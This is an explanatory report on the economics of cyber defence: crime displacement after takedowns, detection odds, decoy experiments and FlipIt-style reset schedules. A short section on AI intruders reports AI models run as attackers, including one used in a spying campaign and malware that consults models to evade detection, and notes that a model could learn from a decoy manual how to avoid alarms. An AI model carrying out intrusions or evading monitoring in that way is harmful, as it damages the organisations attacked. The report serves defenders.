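After the 2018 operation, one large booter absorbed much of the trade. This time, most of the recovery came from small new sites. This is the sixth kind of displacement, with new offenders replacing the 23 booters that never came back. Two major booters, which together claimed over half of all attacks, survived both waves but grew no faster than before. Some customers may also have switched to other services or other methods of attack, but these changes can't be identified from the counts.

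### What lasted longer

Measures that affect the whole trade have sometimes worked for longer than closing individual sites. In October 2016 HackForums, then the largest hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. *Booting the booters* (2019), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that this reduced attacks worldwide for 13 weeks. It also estimated that the 2018 operation cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks, though Vu and colleagues later wrote that attacks recovered in about six. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

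In one of the cheapest measures, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts from December 2017 to June 2018, telling people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. During those six months, attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The apparent effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. This technique of removing excuses suits the booter trade because its customers are often young and mistaken about the law.

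The NCA also tried something close to a hidden tracker. Before the December 2022 seizures, it set up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. The sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, mostly in a short burst after the seizures. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that the larger aim was to make customers distrust every booter, since any of them might belong to the police. Users of HackForums did warn each other about the traps, and expressed more fear of arrest than they had five years earlier. But there were few such posts, and the number of attacks recovered anyway.

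Ransomware gangs earn far more than booters, so they have more reason to rebuild. In February 2024 the NCA led Operation Cronos, in which police from several countries seized LockBit's servers and website. The gang resurfaced a week later. In May the NCA reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73 per cent, and that the number of its affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with its software, had dropped from 194 to 69.

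Arctic Wolf reported a much smaller fall, of 30 per cent, for ransomware as a whole. The two figures cover different places and periods, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the share of attacks that moved. But one would expect a larger fall for LockBit than for ransomware as a whole if some of its affiliates went to work for rivals. The affiliates had skills that another gang could use, and the police had arrested only a few of them.

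The operation against Lumma shows how fast a supplier can return. Lumma is an infostealer, malicious software that collects saved passwords and other data from infected computers, and its developers rent it to other criminals. Microsoft had counted over 394,000 infected Windows machines in two months, and in May 2025 it worked with police and other companies to seize or block about 2,300 of Lumma's web addresses. Trend Micro, a security company, saw activity climb back towards its usual level in June and July. The developers had mainly lost addresses and servers, which cost little to replace, and they still had their code and skills.

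### When moving is easy and when it hurts

A car thief has to travel to his next target. In Mexico, displaced car thefts appeared in neighbouring states but not in distant ones, probably because someone had to drive the stolen cars to a buyer. But an online criminal can use the same tools to attack a company on another continent as easily as one across the street.

Searching for targets also takes less effort online. A thief who has to look at an average of ten cars instead of 1.25 spends eight times as long searching, but a program that scans the internet for unpatched servers can check ten as easily as one. Online criminals can therefore find targets without a visible defence until nearly everyone has it, so partial adoption may discourage them less than partial adoption of immobilisers discouraged car thieves.

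Some moves remain difficult, however. The criminals whom Dodson and colleagues studied could reach thousands of exposed industrial controllers, but they lacked the expertise to attack them and saw little profit in doing so. A ransomware affiliate whose usual gang disappears has to persuade another gang to trust him. Booters easily found new addresses but struggled to win back their old customers.

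Displacement matters less when the substitute is worse for the attacker. Suppose a gang expects a profit of $30,000 from each attack on one kind of company and $12,000 from each attack on the next best kind. If every company of the first kind adopts a defence that makes attacking it unprofitable, the gang moves to the second kind and the number of attacks stays the same. But the gang now expects $18,000 less from each attack. Some members may then prefer a legal job, and the gang has less money for new tools.

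The same reasoning explains why displacement is usually partial. A criminal presumably starts with the option that offers the best return for the effort, so his next choice is probably less attractive. If it is worse than not attacking at all, he stops. Displacement would be complete only if every blocked criminal had another option that was still worth taking.

A substitute crime that is worse for the attacker can also be worse for the victim. A car thief who needs the key may break into the owner's house to get it. A gang that can't make money by encrypting files because its victims have backups might threaten to publish the files instead. Counting crimes or criminals' profits would miss the added harm, so a defender who wants to know whether displacement cancelled the benefit has to compare the harm to victims before and after the target was hardened.

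The booter evidence suggests that police should try to make the trade permanently less convenient. Vu and colleagues argue that repeated seizures, adverts and loss of trust could make attacks-for-hire harder to sell at scale, so that only the few people skilled enough to launch attacks themselves would carry on. They would count that as a success even though attacks would not stop. The goal is plausible, but so far the attack counts show only interruptions of a few weeks.

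### When only one target will do

The most expensive Dutch cars were an exception to the general success of immobilisers. A thief with a buyer for a particular BMW does not want the unprotected Opel parked beside it. Similarly, an attacker who wants one company's secrets has little reason to switch to an easier target, so being better defended than other companies gives that company little protection.

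Displacement still happens, but mainly between routes into the same target. Suppose an attacker could steal a company's designs by phishing at an expected cost of $50,000 per success, by breaking into a supplier at $80,000, or by recruiting an employee at $400,000. If the company makes phishing so difficult that a success would cost $1 million, the attacker goes through the supplier, and the cost of the theft rises by only $30,000. Spending more on phishing defenses would not raise it further. To raise the attacker's cost to $400,000, the company has to close off the supplier route as well.

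The cost that matters is what the attacker expects to spend per success by the cheapest route. The defender should therefore work on that route until another is cheaper, then move to that one. With a population of cars, by contrast, securing most of them helps even if a few remain easy to steal.

Sparse hidden traps also work much less well against an attacker who wants one particular target. Traps in 2 per cent of cars catch a chop shop because it handles so many cars. A spy who breaks into one company meets only the traps in that company, so traps elsewhere hardly matter unless he practises on other victims first. To catch him, the company would have to fill its own network with traps.

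Takedowns of criminal services would probably do little to such an attacker, which may have built its tools in-house. If it gives up on the target, it may still get what it wanted another way, such as by developing its own version of the design it meant to steal. A company can keep all the benefit of its own hardening here, since it isn't pushing the attacker onto its neighbours, except for any supplier or partner whose network leads back to the company.

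## What detection does to an intruder's chances

A company that fills its network with traps accepts that some intruders will get in and hopes to catch them before they reach what they came for. How much the traps hinder an intruder depends on how likely he is to give himself away and on what the company does when it notices him.

### The defender's dilemma

Security staff often say they face the defender's dilemma, meaning that they must stop every attack because an attacker needs only one success. The risk grows with the number of computers. If each computer has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an intruder in during a year, a firm with ten computers has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in that year, and a firm with 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance.

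*The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015), a RAND study sponsored by the network equipment maker Juniper Networks, models this problem. In the model's first year, attackers have a foothold in 11 per cent of small organisations and 95 per cent of very large ones. Of the 18 heads of security the researchers interviewed, only two thought things might improve within five years.

Detection falls short partly because attackers adapt to it. Early firewalls filtered traffic by its type and destination, so attackers hid malicious code in permitted traffic. Defenders then began comparing traffic with signatures, which are patterns found in known attacks, and attackers responded with malware that changes its own code without changing what it does. When defenders began running suspicious programs in an isolated environment first, attackers made their programs wait until the test was over.

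In Libicki and colleagues' model, tools that attackers could learn to get around lost an average of 65 per cent of their effectiveness over ten years. By the end, the twelve best tools included only one of these, and it was new that year. Tools such as configuration management, which tracks the machines and software on a network, stayed useful longer.

The total cost of attacks, including the money and inconvenience of defending against them, rose by 38 per cent. Most of the rise came from defence. In the study's breakdown, losses grew by about 10 per cent while the cost of defence more than doubled. (The breakdown gives a total rise of 35 per cent, slightly below the headline figure.) These numbers depend on the study's assumptions, including how fast attackers adapt, so they show how defence could cost more each year just to hold losses nearly steady, but are not evidence that this happened.

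### The intruder's dilemma

Once inside, an intruder must avoid being detected at all, while the defender needs to detect him only once. Bejtlich (2009) called this the intruder's dilemma in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. A single clue is enough to start an investigation, and an intruder leaves more clues as he touches more machines.

Many defenders divide an intrusion into steps with the Cyber Kill Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, list its seven stages:

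1. Reconnaissance: studying the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing the exploit and the malicious program.
3. Delivery: getting them to the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: using the flaw.
5. Installation: setting up a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: connecting the foothold to the attacker's own servers.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came to do, such as copying files.

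If the attacker needs every stage to work, the defender can stop the attack at any of them. The second stage usually happens on the attacker's own computers, where the defender can't see it, but the later stages leave traces in the defender's network.

If each step independently has the same chance *d* of giving the intruder away, the chance of completing *n* steps undetected is (1 − *d*)^*n*. The table uses 32 steps, as in AISI's simulated company network. The last column assumes that the defender throws the intruder out as soon as a step gives him away, and that the intruder then starts again from the beginning.

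| Chance of detection at each step | Chance of finishing unseen | Average steps of work per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 33 |
| 1% | 72% | 38 |
| 5% | 19% | 83 |
| 10% | 3% | 281 |

A defender who misses 95 per cent of what an intruder does can therefore still stop four out of five intrusions and make each success take 2.6 times as much work.

Detection also makes attackers invest in new methods. Dan Guido, whose company built a product for testing networks against common attack methods, argued in *C2* (Guido, 2014) that attackers lack the resources to invest equally in every way of breaking in, staying in and communicating with their tools. They favour methods that work in the most places. If defenders learn to spot those methods, attackers have to spend time and money on others.

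### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Detections at different steps are not independent. Suppose half of all intruders use a method that the company's monitoring can't detect, and the other half face a 10 per cent chance of detection at each step. The average chance is still 5 per cent, but 52 per cent of intruders finish unseen, compared with 19 per cent if every intruder faced a 5 per cent chance. Some spies have found such a method. They work from routers and remote-access devices, which typically lack the monitoring software used on laptops and servers, according to *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026).

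Somebody also has to act on the alarm. A security company's product warned the American retailer Target of a problem in its network, and Target apparently ignored the warning. Libicki and colleagues add that nobody reported how many similar warnings had turned out to be false. If software detects 5 per cent of an intruder's steps but staff have time to investigate only one alarm in 20, the effective chance of detection is 0.25 per cent per step, and the intruder stays unseen 92 per cent of the time. He can improve his odds further by planting minor malware that sets off more alarms.

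The chance of detection falls as attackers learn how a tool works. In the RAND model, tools lose 65 per cent of their effectiveness this way. If a tool that catches 5 per cent of an intruder's steps lost that much, the intruder's chance of finishing unseen would rise from 19 to 57 per cent.

Even a correct alarm does little to hinder an intruder if the response is slow. Many criminal gangs rely on partners who make the first break-in and then hand over access. Kutscher reports that the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The partners now install the gang's tools during the break-in. The gang may still take hours to do its damage, but a company can no longer wait until the next day to clean up a minor infection. If it doesn't notice until the files are gone, the intruder already has what he wanted, and the company can only try to make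 the files less useful or help the police.

### How long intruders stay hidden

In 2025, the median intrusion that Mandiant investigated went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a back door that spies install on network devices, lasted 393 days on average, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM, they had no record of how the intruder got in.

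These figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and asked Mandiant to investigate. They leave out spies whom nobody has found, so the typical spy probably stays hidden for longer than 122 days. The median for all intrusions is low partly because ransomware gangs announce themselves. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker rather than by detecting it. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of all cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024.

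If a spy is equally likely to be discovered on any day, a median of 122 days to discovery implies a daily chance of just under 0.6 per cent. A spy who could finish in two weeks would leave undetected about 92 per cent of the time. In *Incident Detection Paradigms*, a 2009 post on his TaoSecurity blog, Bejtlich conceded that short stays and small thefts are harder to detect, but he considered both good for the defence. That is true if the spy wants to read a company's email for years, but less reassuring if he wants an encryption key, which is tiny and takes a moment to copy.

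Intruders also make each step harder to detect by using what is already on the network. Mandiant finds that both criminals and spies use legitimate tools and the built-in functions of the victim's systems. Some spies prefer valid logins to malware, so their activity looks like an administrator's. Others use a router's traffic-recording function to collect passwords passing through it, without accessing an employee's computer.

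Some intruders then wipe the logs. Mandiant advises sending a copy of every log to a separate system immediately, and setting off an alarm if the copies stop arriving. That way the intruder can't erase the record of what he has already done, and he alerts the defenders if he stops the copying.

### Clues that are hard to change

An intruder who learns what gave him away can change it, and some clues are much easier to change than others. In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the kinds of clues by how much trouble detecting each kind causes an attacker, and called the ranking the pyramid of pain. The table lists them from the bottom of the pyramid to the top, and the right-hand column gives typical examples of the work an attacker must do to change them.

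| Clue | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of a malicious file | Alter one character in the file |
| Internet address | Use another server |
| Domain name | Register another name |
| Traces on a machine or network, such as an odd file name | Find out what leaves the trace and reprogram it |
| Tool | Write or buy a replacement and learn to use it |
| Way of working | Learn to do the job differently |

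The ranking is consistent with how quickly Lumma's developers recovered after losing mainly things near the bottom of the pyramid. Malware that rewrites itself changes its fingerprint automatically, so blocking a known file barely hinders its maker.

Kutscher therefore advises defenders to look for unusual behaviour instead of relying on lists of known addresses and files. But behaviour is ambiguous. An administrator who copies a whole database at midnight may be stealing it or backing it up, so the clues that are hardest for an attacker to change can also take the most work for a defender to check.

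AI may make some of the upper levels easier to change. Mandiant has seen malware, called PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that consults an AI model while it runs in order to evade detection. If a model can also write a replacement tool in an afternoon, losing the old one will set an intruder back less. Intruders may still find it harder to change their whole way of working, because that depends on what the victim's network allows.

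### Decoys and deliberate friction

A decoy is a fake machine, file or account that employees have no reason to use. An alarm from a decoy is therefore much less likely to be false than one that depends on judging whether an administrator is behaving oddly.

Decoys can waste an intruder's time as well as reveal him. *Sludge for Good*, by Dykstra, Shortridge and colleagues, calls this kind of friction "sludge", a term from behavioural economics, and proposes using it against attackers. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the term for friction that stops people from getting something that would benefit them, such as the many steps needed to cancel a subscription.

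Some sludge is part of a system's normal design, such as limiting login attempts, slowing down a suspicious connection, and running tasks on servers that shut down within seconds of finishing (Dykstra et al., 2022, an earlier version of the paper). Sludge can also rely on deception, as when Emmanuel Macron's campaign created false email accounts and documents to slow down Russian hackers before the French presidential election of 2017. The files that later appeared online included both forgeries and real emails, but there is no official analysis of whether the forgeries delayed anyone.

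In a laboratory test that Dykstra and colleagues cite, decoys that replied slowly lengthened the average attack from 243 to 688 seconds and made attacks less successful. Blocking attackers outright wasted less of their time but reduced their success further. A defender may therefore have to choose between wasting attackers' time and stopping them. Wasting their time makes more sense when they are stuck on a decoy, where they can do no harm.

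### Professional testers against decoys

The best evidence on decoys comes from *The Tularosa Study*, an experiment by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues on how deception affects skilled attackers. The participants were red teamers, professionals whom organisations hire to attack their networks and find weaknesses. Earlier experiments had mostly used students or other non-experts.

The 139 participants each spent a day attacking an identical copy of a simulated network. They played a skilled hacking group that already had a foothold and wanted to gather information without endangering later operations. The network had 50 real machines. For about half the participants, it also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real machines but could not be broken into. The researchers told some participants in each half that there might be deception on the network.

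Ferguson-Walter and colleagues analysed data from 123 of the participants. The table shows the average number of successful exploits that each group reported. It also shows how often attack-detection software, which the researchers later ran on the recorded traffic, detected EternalBlue being used against real machines. EternalBlue, the exploit participants used most, targets Windows file sharing.

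| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported | EternalBlue alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Participants who faced decoys sent 35 per cent of their network traffic to the decoys. Every one of these participants set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful exploit against a real machine, so a defender who was watching would have had a chance to respond before losing anything.

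Warning people about deception did not help them avoid it. Among those who faced decoys, people who had been warned touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for people who had not, apparently because some of the warned group looked for the deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real machines for fakes. Some people who were warned but faced no decoys blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there, although a warning alone had no statistically significant effect.

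The result for stolen files is weaker. The researchers found evidence that 13 participants without decoys copied valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 5.5 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent cut-off, yet the discussion in the paper calls it significant. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures and left out non-significant results for lack of space, so a few of the published differences may be flukes. (The averages don't all agree either. The paper gives 1.4 successful exploits for the two decoy groups combined, which is lower than the figure for either group.)

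The decoys doubled the number of machines on the network, so part of their effect may have come from giving participants more to search, which would also happen in a real network. A bigger limitation is that participants had one day, while more than half said they usually spend a week or longer on such a job. There were also no live defenders and no penalty for conspicuous activity, so a real spy would probably have been more careful.

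An earlier pilot suggests what a careful attacker would do. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a three-person team that attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. In the first attack, the team didn't know about the decoys and aimed 83 per cent of its exploits at them, although they made up only 19 per cent of the machines. The team members blamed their typing or their tools for the failures. Before the last attack, the researchers gave them the decoy system's user guide. They still found the decoys hard to identify, but they now knew what set off the alarm and avoided it by sending nothing over the network and using older, slower methods.

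The two experiments suggest that a defender can safely tell attackers that decoys exist but should not let them learn how the decoys work. A patient attacker who learns this may escape detection, but the attack takes longer.

Another controlled experiment supports the main result. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues put the deception on individual machines and asked computer specialists to steal data from a virtual network. Significantly fewer specialists completed the task when there was deception, and those who did took longer.

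### When the intruder is an AI

Irregular's tests suggest that AI models have improved faster at breaking in than at hiding. AISI's simulated break-ins provide little evidence about hiding, because setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models.

Evidence from real intrusions is inconclusive. Mandiant did not consider AI the direct cause of the breaches in 2025, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures. But it did find one program, QUIETVAULT, that exploits legitimate tools in a new way. QUIETVAULT, which steals logins, checked infected machines for AI assistants that the owner had installed and used them to search for files. A monitoring system could easily mistake this activity for a programmer at work.

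Cheap AI labour also reduces what detection costs the attacker. With a 5 per cent chance of detection at each of 32 steps, an intruder needs about five attempts per success. If a full attempt takes $20,000 of experts' time, each success costs at most $103,000. If it takes $168 of computing, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at Zero Energy did, each success costs at most $870. Throwing out an AI intruder therefore achieves little unless the defender also closes the route it used or learns enough to make its tools useless elsewhere.

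Decoys may keep more of their value against AI attackers. A decoy raises the alarm no matter who or what touches it, though an AI model presumably won't get discouraged as some of the red teamers did. Models can also be wrong about what they have found, as Claude Code was about some logins in the 2025 spying campaign, and planting false logins might confuse them further. However, a model could also read a decoy system's manual, as the pilot team did, and use what it learned on every network it attacked.

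### When each dilemma holds

The defender's dilemma describes getting in well, especially to a large organisation. It also describes the whole attack when the intruder needs only a few steps after entry or nobody is watching. A gang that needs five steps to encrypt a small firm's files, with a 1 per cent chance of detection at each step, will finish undetected 95 per cent of the time.

The intruder's dilemma holds when the route inside is long, the defender can see most of it, and somebody responds before the intruder reaches the end. A spy who has to cross a big company's network to reach one database may well be in this position. A large network is harder to defend at the perimeter, but its size can help the defender inside if the company uses it to put more steps between the entrance and anything valuable. If each step carries a 5 per cent chance of detection, lengthening the route from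 16 steps to 32 cuts the intruder's chance of finishing undetected from 44 to 19 per cent.

A spy with a valid login and a foothold on an unmonitored router can escape the intruder's dilemma for a year or more. More alarms on laptops won't catch him. The company has to either monitor the router or find a way to remove intruders it hasn't detected. Monitoring the router may be difficult because, as Bejtlich noted, the security team often doesn't own the machines it needs to watch.

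## Evicting hidden intruders on a schedule

A company can remove undetected intruders by regularly replacing everything they might be relying on. It can issue new passwords and encryption keys, wipe its machines, and reinstall their software. But each reset costs money and interrupts people's work, so the company has to decide how often to do it.

In 2011 intruders broke into RSA, a security company, reportedly to steal secrets from the organisations that relied on its login tokens. Researchers at RSA and MIT responded with a game about this decision, which van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) set out in *FlipIt*. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource. Each can press a button, which costs a fixed amount and gives that player control until the other presses theirs. Neither sees the other's presses, so a player finds out who had control only by pressing, and the press is wasted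 if that player already had it. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of pressing.

The resource can be small or large:

| Resource | Defender's move | Attacker's move |
|---|---|---|
| Email account | Change the password | Buy the password from a criminal, or trick the user into revealing it |
| Encryption key | Issue a new key, known as key rotation | Steal the key from a server |
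| Virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others) | Restore a clean copy | Exploit a flaw in its software |
| Whole network | Change every password and reinstall every critical server | Carry out a full break-in |

### How often to reset

In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals and neither knows when the other will move. Suppose the defender resets the resource *a* times a day and the attacker strikes less often, *b* times a day. Resets are then 1/*a* days apart, and the chance that an attack falls between any two consecutive resets is *b*/*a*. On average, the attack comes halfway through that gap, and the attacker keeps control until the next reset. The attacker therefore controls the resource for a fraction *b*/(2*a*) of the time.

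Let *k*₀ be the cost of a reset and *k*₁ the cost of an attack, both measured in days of control. The scores are:

Attacker: *b*/(2*a*) − *k*₁*b*

Defender: 1 − *b*/(2*a*) − *k*₀*a*

The attacker's score equals *b* times (1/(2*a*) − *k*₁), which is the number of attacks per day multiplied by the net gain from each. An attack gives him an average stay of 1/(2*a*) days, or half a gap. If that is worth more than *k*₁, he should attack more often, and if it is worth less, he should stop. He has no reason to change his rate only when the two are equal, at *a* = 1/(2*k*₁).

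For the defender, resetting slightly more often reduces the intruder's time at a rate of *b*/(2*a*²) and adds cost at a rate of *k*₀. The two balance when *b* = 2*k*₀*a*², which becomes *b* = *k*₀/(2*k*₁²) after substituting the value of *a*. As long as a reset costs less than an attack, *a* and *b* are an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing its rate alone.

Suppose a reset costs the defender the value of one day of control, and an attack costs the attacker the value of ten. The defender resets every 20 days and the attacker strikes every 200. Each successful attack gives the intruder ten days of control on average, so the attacker breaks even. The intruder has control 5 per cent of the time and the defender spends another 5 per cent of the resource's value on resets, which leaves the defender with a score of 90 per cent. By comparison, the spies in Mandiant's investigations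 had typically stayed for 122 days before anyone noticed them.

The attacker's score is zero, the same as if he didn't play. But if he stopped, the defender would reset less often to save money, and attacking would become worthwhile again.

### Committing to a faster schedule

The defender can escape this cycle by committing to a schedule and making sure the attacker knows about it. If the company resets every 19 days whatever happens, an attack still uses resources worth ten days of control but yields only 9.5 days on average, so a rational attacker gives up. The company then loses 5.3 per cent to resets and nothing to intruders, which raises its score from 90 to almost 95 per cent.

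The company has hardly changed what it does, and nearly all of the gain comes from the attacker leaving, as with Ebel and Mitra's price of deterrence. But the company has to keep paying for resets that never seem to catch anybody, and a manager looking for savings may well cut them.

The table gives the results for other attack costs, calculated from van Dijk and colleagues' formulas with a reset that costs one day.

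| Cost of an attack | Reset interval in equilibrium | Attacker's share of control | Defender's score in equilibrium | Defender's score with a slightly faster, committed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | 5% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 days | 10 days | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 days | 4 days | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 day | 2 days | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Commitment becomes more valuable as attacks get cheaper, but only up to a point. Van Dijk and colleagues show that once an attack costs less than about 54 per cent as much as a reset, the defender does better to tolerate the attacker than to evict him.

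Cheaper resets reduce what the company spends but not how often it must reset, because the deterrent interval depends only on the attacker's cost. Restoring a virtual machine takes a couple of minutes, whereas rebuilding a physical one means wiping it and reinstalling everything. If a reset cost a tenth of the resource's daily value instead of all of it, the company would still have to reset every 19 days, but would spend about 0.5 per cent of the resource's value instead of 5.3 per cent.

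### Attackers who learn the timing

Everything so far assumes that the attacker doesn't know when the next reset is due. But many companies make everyone change passwords every 90 days, and an attacker can learn or work out such a policy and then attack just after each reset. Against a 20-day schedule, he would pay for one attack every 20 days and have control almost all the time. To make this unprofitable, the company would have to reset more than once every ten days, twice as often as before.

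The alternative is to reset at random. In the version that van Dijk and colleagues analyse, the chance of a reset is the same every day, so knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help an attacker predict the next. Their formulas imply that if resets still average one every 20 days, the attacker's best plan is to strike about every 34 days, which would give him control 48 per cent of the time instead of nearly 100.

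Driving an intruder out altogether takes one reset every ten days on average, whether the timing is random or fixed. Random timing mainly helps a company that can't afford to reset that often.

A mixture of fixed and random timing works better. Purely random resets sometimes come within a day or two of each other, which mostly wastes the second. Van Dijk and colleagues simulated a defender who waits a fixed time after each reset and then a random time before the next. When an attack cost ten units of time and a reset cost five, a fixed wait of 12 units plus a random wait averaging about six kept the attacker out. Purely random resets had to come every ten units on average to do the same. The mixture raised the defender's score from 50 per cent to 72 per cent.

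Oakley and Oprea (2019), in *QFlip*, built a program that starts with no knowledge of its opponent and learns when to move by trial and error. It scores a gain when it retakes the resource and a loss when it moves while already in control, and it comes to favour the moments that have scored well. Against an opponent who moved every 50 turns, it learned to move immediately afterwards. In its quickest configuration, it came close to the best possible score after 8,000 turns, or 160 of the opponent's moves. If each turn were a day, this would take 22 years. A real attacker would more likely learn the schedule from the company's password policy, so the result is better evidence that fixed schedules are exploitable in principle than that attackers will learn them by trial and error.

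Random timing also loses much of its value if the attacker can tell when a reset has happened, for example by trying to log in with a stolen password. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues point out in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* that this carries some risk, since a failed login may prompt an investigation. But an attacker who can check safely every day can attack again the day after a reset, even if the reset was unscheduled.

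Fixed intervals can be better when the attacker can observe resets. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, assume that the attacker sees every reset but needs a varying amount of time to break back in. They prove that if these times all follow the same probability distribution, the defender's best response is to reset at regular intervals. The longer it has been since a reset, the more likely it is that the intruder is back, so an extra day in a long gap protects less than an extra day in a short one. Equal gaps therefore give the most protection for a given number of resets. A company should randomise its resets if attackers can predict them but can't observe them.

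### What it costs to protect passwords and keys

Bowers and colleagues estimate costs for two practical cases. The first is a corporate email account, which they assume is worth $2 a day to both defender and attacker. They put the cost of a password reset at $17, based on a 2004 study of a company's help-desk calls. For the price of a stolen password, they use the $4 to $30 charged on criminal markets in 2008. The prices are old and the account's value is a guess, but the pattern is still informative.

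If stolen passwords cost $4, the company's best random schedule averages one reset every 289 days, and by the paper's formulas the attacker has control about 94 per cent of the time. If they cost $20, the company can drive the attacker out by resetting every ten days on average. But this costs $1.70 a day to protect an account worth $2, and it would annoy users, who would have to keep thinking of new passwords. The company would do better to make the password harder to steal or less useful by itself. Bowers and colleagues suggest requiring a second proof of identity.

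The second case is much more favourable. A company has 10,000 keys that control access to employees' documents, and replacing each key costs $1. Bowers and colleagues assume that an attack costs $10,000 and captures all the keys. They also assume that each captured key earns the attacker $4 a year and costs the company $200 a year in leaked documents. The attacker needs three months of access to recover the $10,000, so he gives up if the company replaces its keys slightly more often than that. Replacing them that often costs the company about $4 per key per year.

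Resets work well here because replacing a key is cheap and the company, which loses 50 times as much as the attacker gains, needs only to remove the attacker's profit. Even if AI cut the cost of the attack to $1,000, replacing the keys every nine days would cost about $40 per key a year, well below the $200 the company would lose. The $200 is the least certain figure, since Bowers and colleagues took it from an estimate of the one-off cost of a stolen record and treated it as a yearly loss.

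Detecting thefts makes the schedule even cheaper. Assume the company has a one in 10,000 chance of noticing the theft of any particular key, and that noticing one theft lets it make all the stolen keys worthless. An attacker who takes all 10,000 keys then has a 63 per cent chance of getting nothing. This lets the company wait 248 days between replacements, which costs $1.47 per key per year.

### Several machines, limited budgets and insiders

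*FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extends the game to a network with several resources. The attacker needs all of them in one version and only one in the other. A defender can create the first situation by splitting a key among several servers so that no single part is useful, as Bowers and colleagues suggest. An attacker then has to control every server at once, while the defender can shut him out by retaking any one of them.

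If each machine is valuable by itself, a company with a limited budget may have to choose which ones to protect. Suppose the company has 100 equally valuable servers but can reset only one a day, and the attacker can see the resets. Retaking a server costs him as much as ten days of controlling it is worth. If the company resets all the servers in turn, each is reset every 100 days, and the attacker can retake each one right after its reset and control nearly everything. If the company resets only nine servers, each every nine days, those nine become unprofitable to attack, but it loses the other 91. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal allocation when the machines differ in value and cost and the defender announces the schedule first.

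Resets also don't stop an employee from leaking information, because the company gives him a new password like everyone else. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider who takes or leaks a share of what the defender controls. He may be malicious, careless or in the attacker's pay. Suppose a careless employee in the earlier example leaks 20 per cent. Under the paper's formulas, the company still resets every 20 days, but its score falls from 90 to 70 per cent, and the outside attacker strikes every 160 days instead of every 200. With any of these insiders, the company has a positive score only if it moves faster than the attacker.

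It is harder to believe their result that a company facing a malicious insider can sometimes do better if its resets cost more. The outsider then keeps control for longer, so the insider has less to steal and may not try. This follows from the assumption that an insider can take only what the defender currently controls, but a real employee can copy a document even when an outsider also has access to it.

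Experiments with people test a different assumption, that the players are good at timing. *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game* (Nochenson and Grossklags, 2013) studied how people play when they can choose only when to act. Grossklags and Reitter (2014) ran two more experiments online in which players had little information and little time to decide. *An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game* (Basak, Cerny and colleagues, 2018) used the game to study whether a defender could predict how different types of attacker will behave. How volunteers play a game is weak evidence of how a spy agency behaves, because an agency can take weeks over a decision. Evidence from real attacks would be more useful, but *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) reported no earlier research that specifically compared such games with the timing of real incidents.

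### When the intruder can come straight back

In FlipIt, every move works and every attack costs the same. Neither is true of real networks, and both assumptions flatter the defender.

A reset can fail to remove the intruder. Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of a company that patches a machine after someone has broken in with a zero-day. The patch closes other flaws, but only reinstalling the software removes him. They and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) both suggest a version of the game in which moves sometimes fail. In the earlier example, if each reset independently has a 50 per cent chance of removing the intruder, he stays for an average of 30 days instead of ten under a 20-day schedule. The company would have to reset every six days to make a ten-day attack unprofitable, and would spend 17 per cent of the resource's value instead of 5.

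If the failures have a common cause, no schedule will help. A spy with a back door on a router, like those Mandiant found, could keep access after any number of password changes and collect the new passwords as they pass through it. The company also has to reset the router, preferably first.

A reset can also remove the intruder but leave his route open. A clean copy of a server has the same flaws as the original unless someone has updated the copy. The first attack may have cost ten days' worth of control because the attacker had to find a flaw and write an exploit. Reusing that exploit might cost half a day's worth. To make returning unprofitable, the company would have to reset more than once a day, and if each reset costs a day's worth of control, it would be spending more than the resource is worth. The relevant cost is therefore that of getting back in, not of getting in the first time.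 Closing the route before a reset raises that cost, as does replacing passwords with passkeys.

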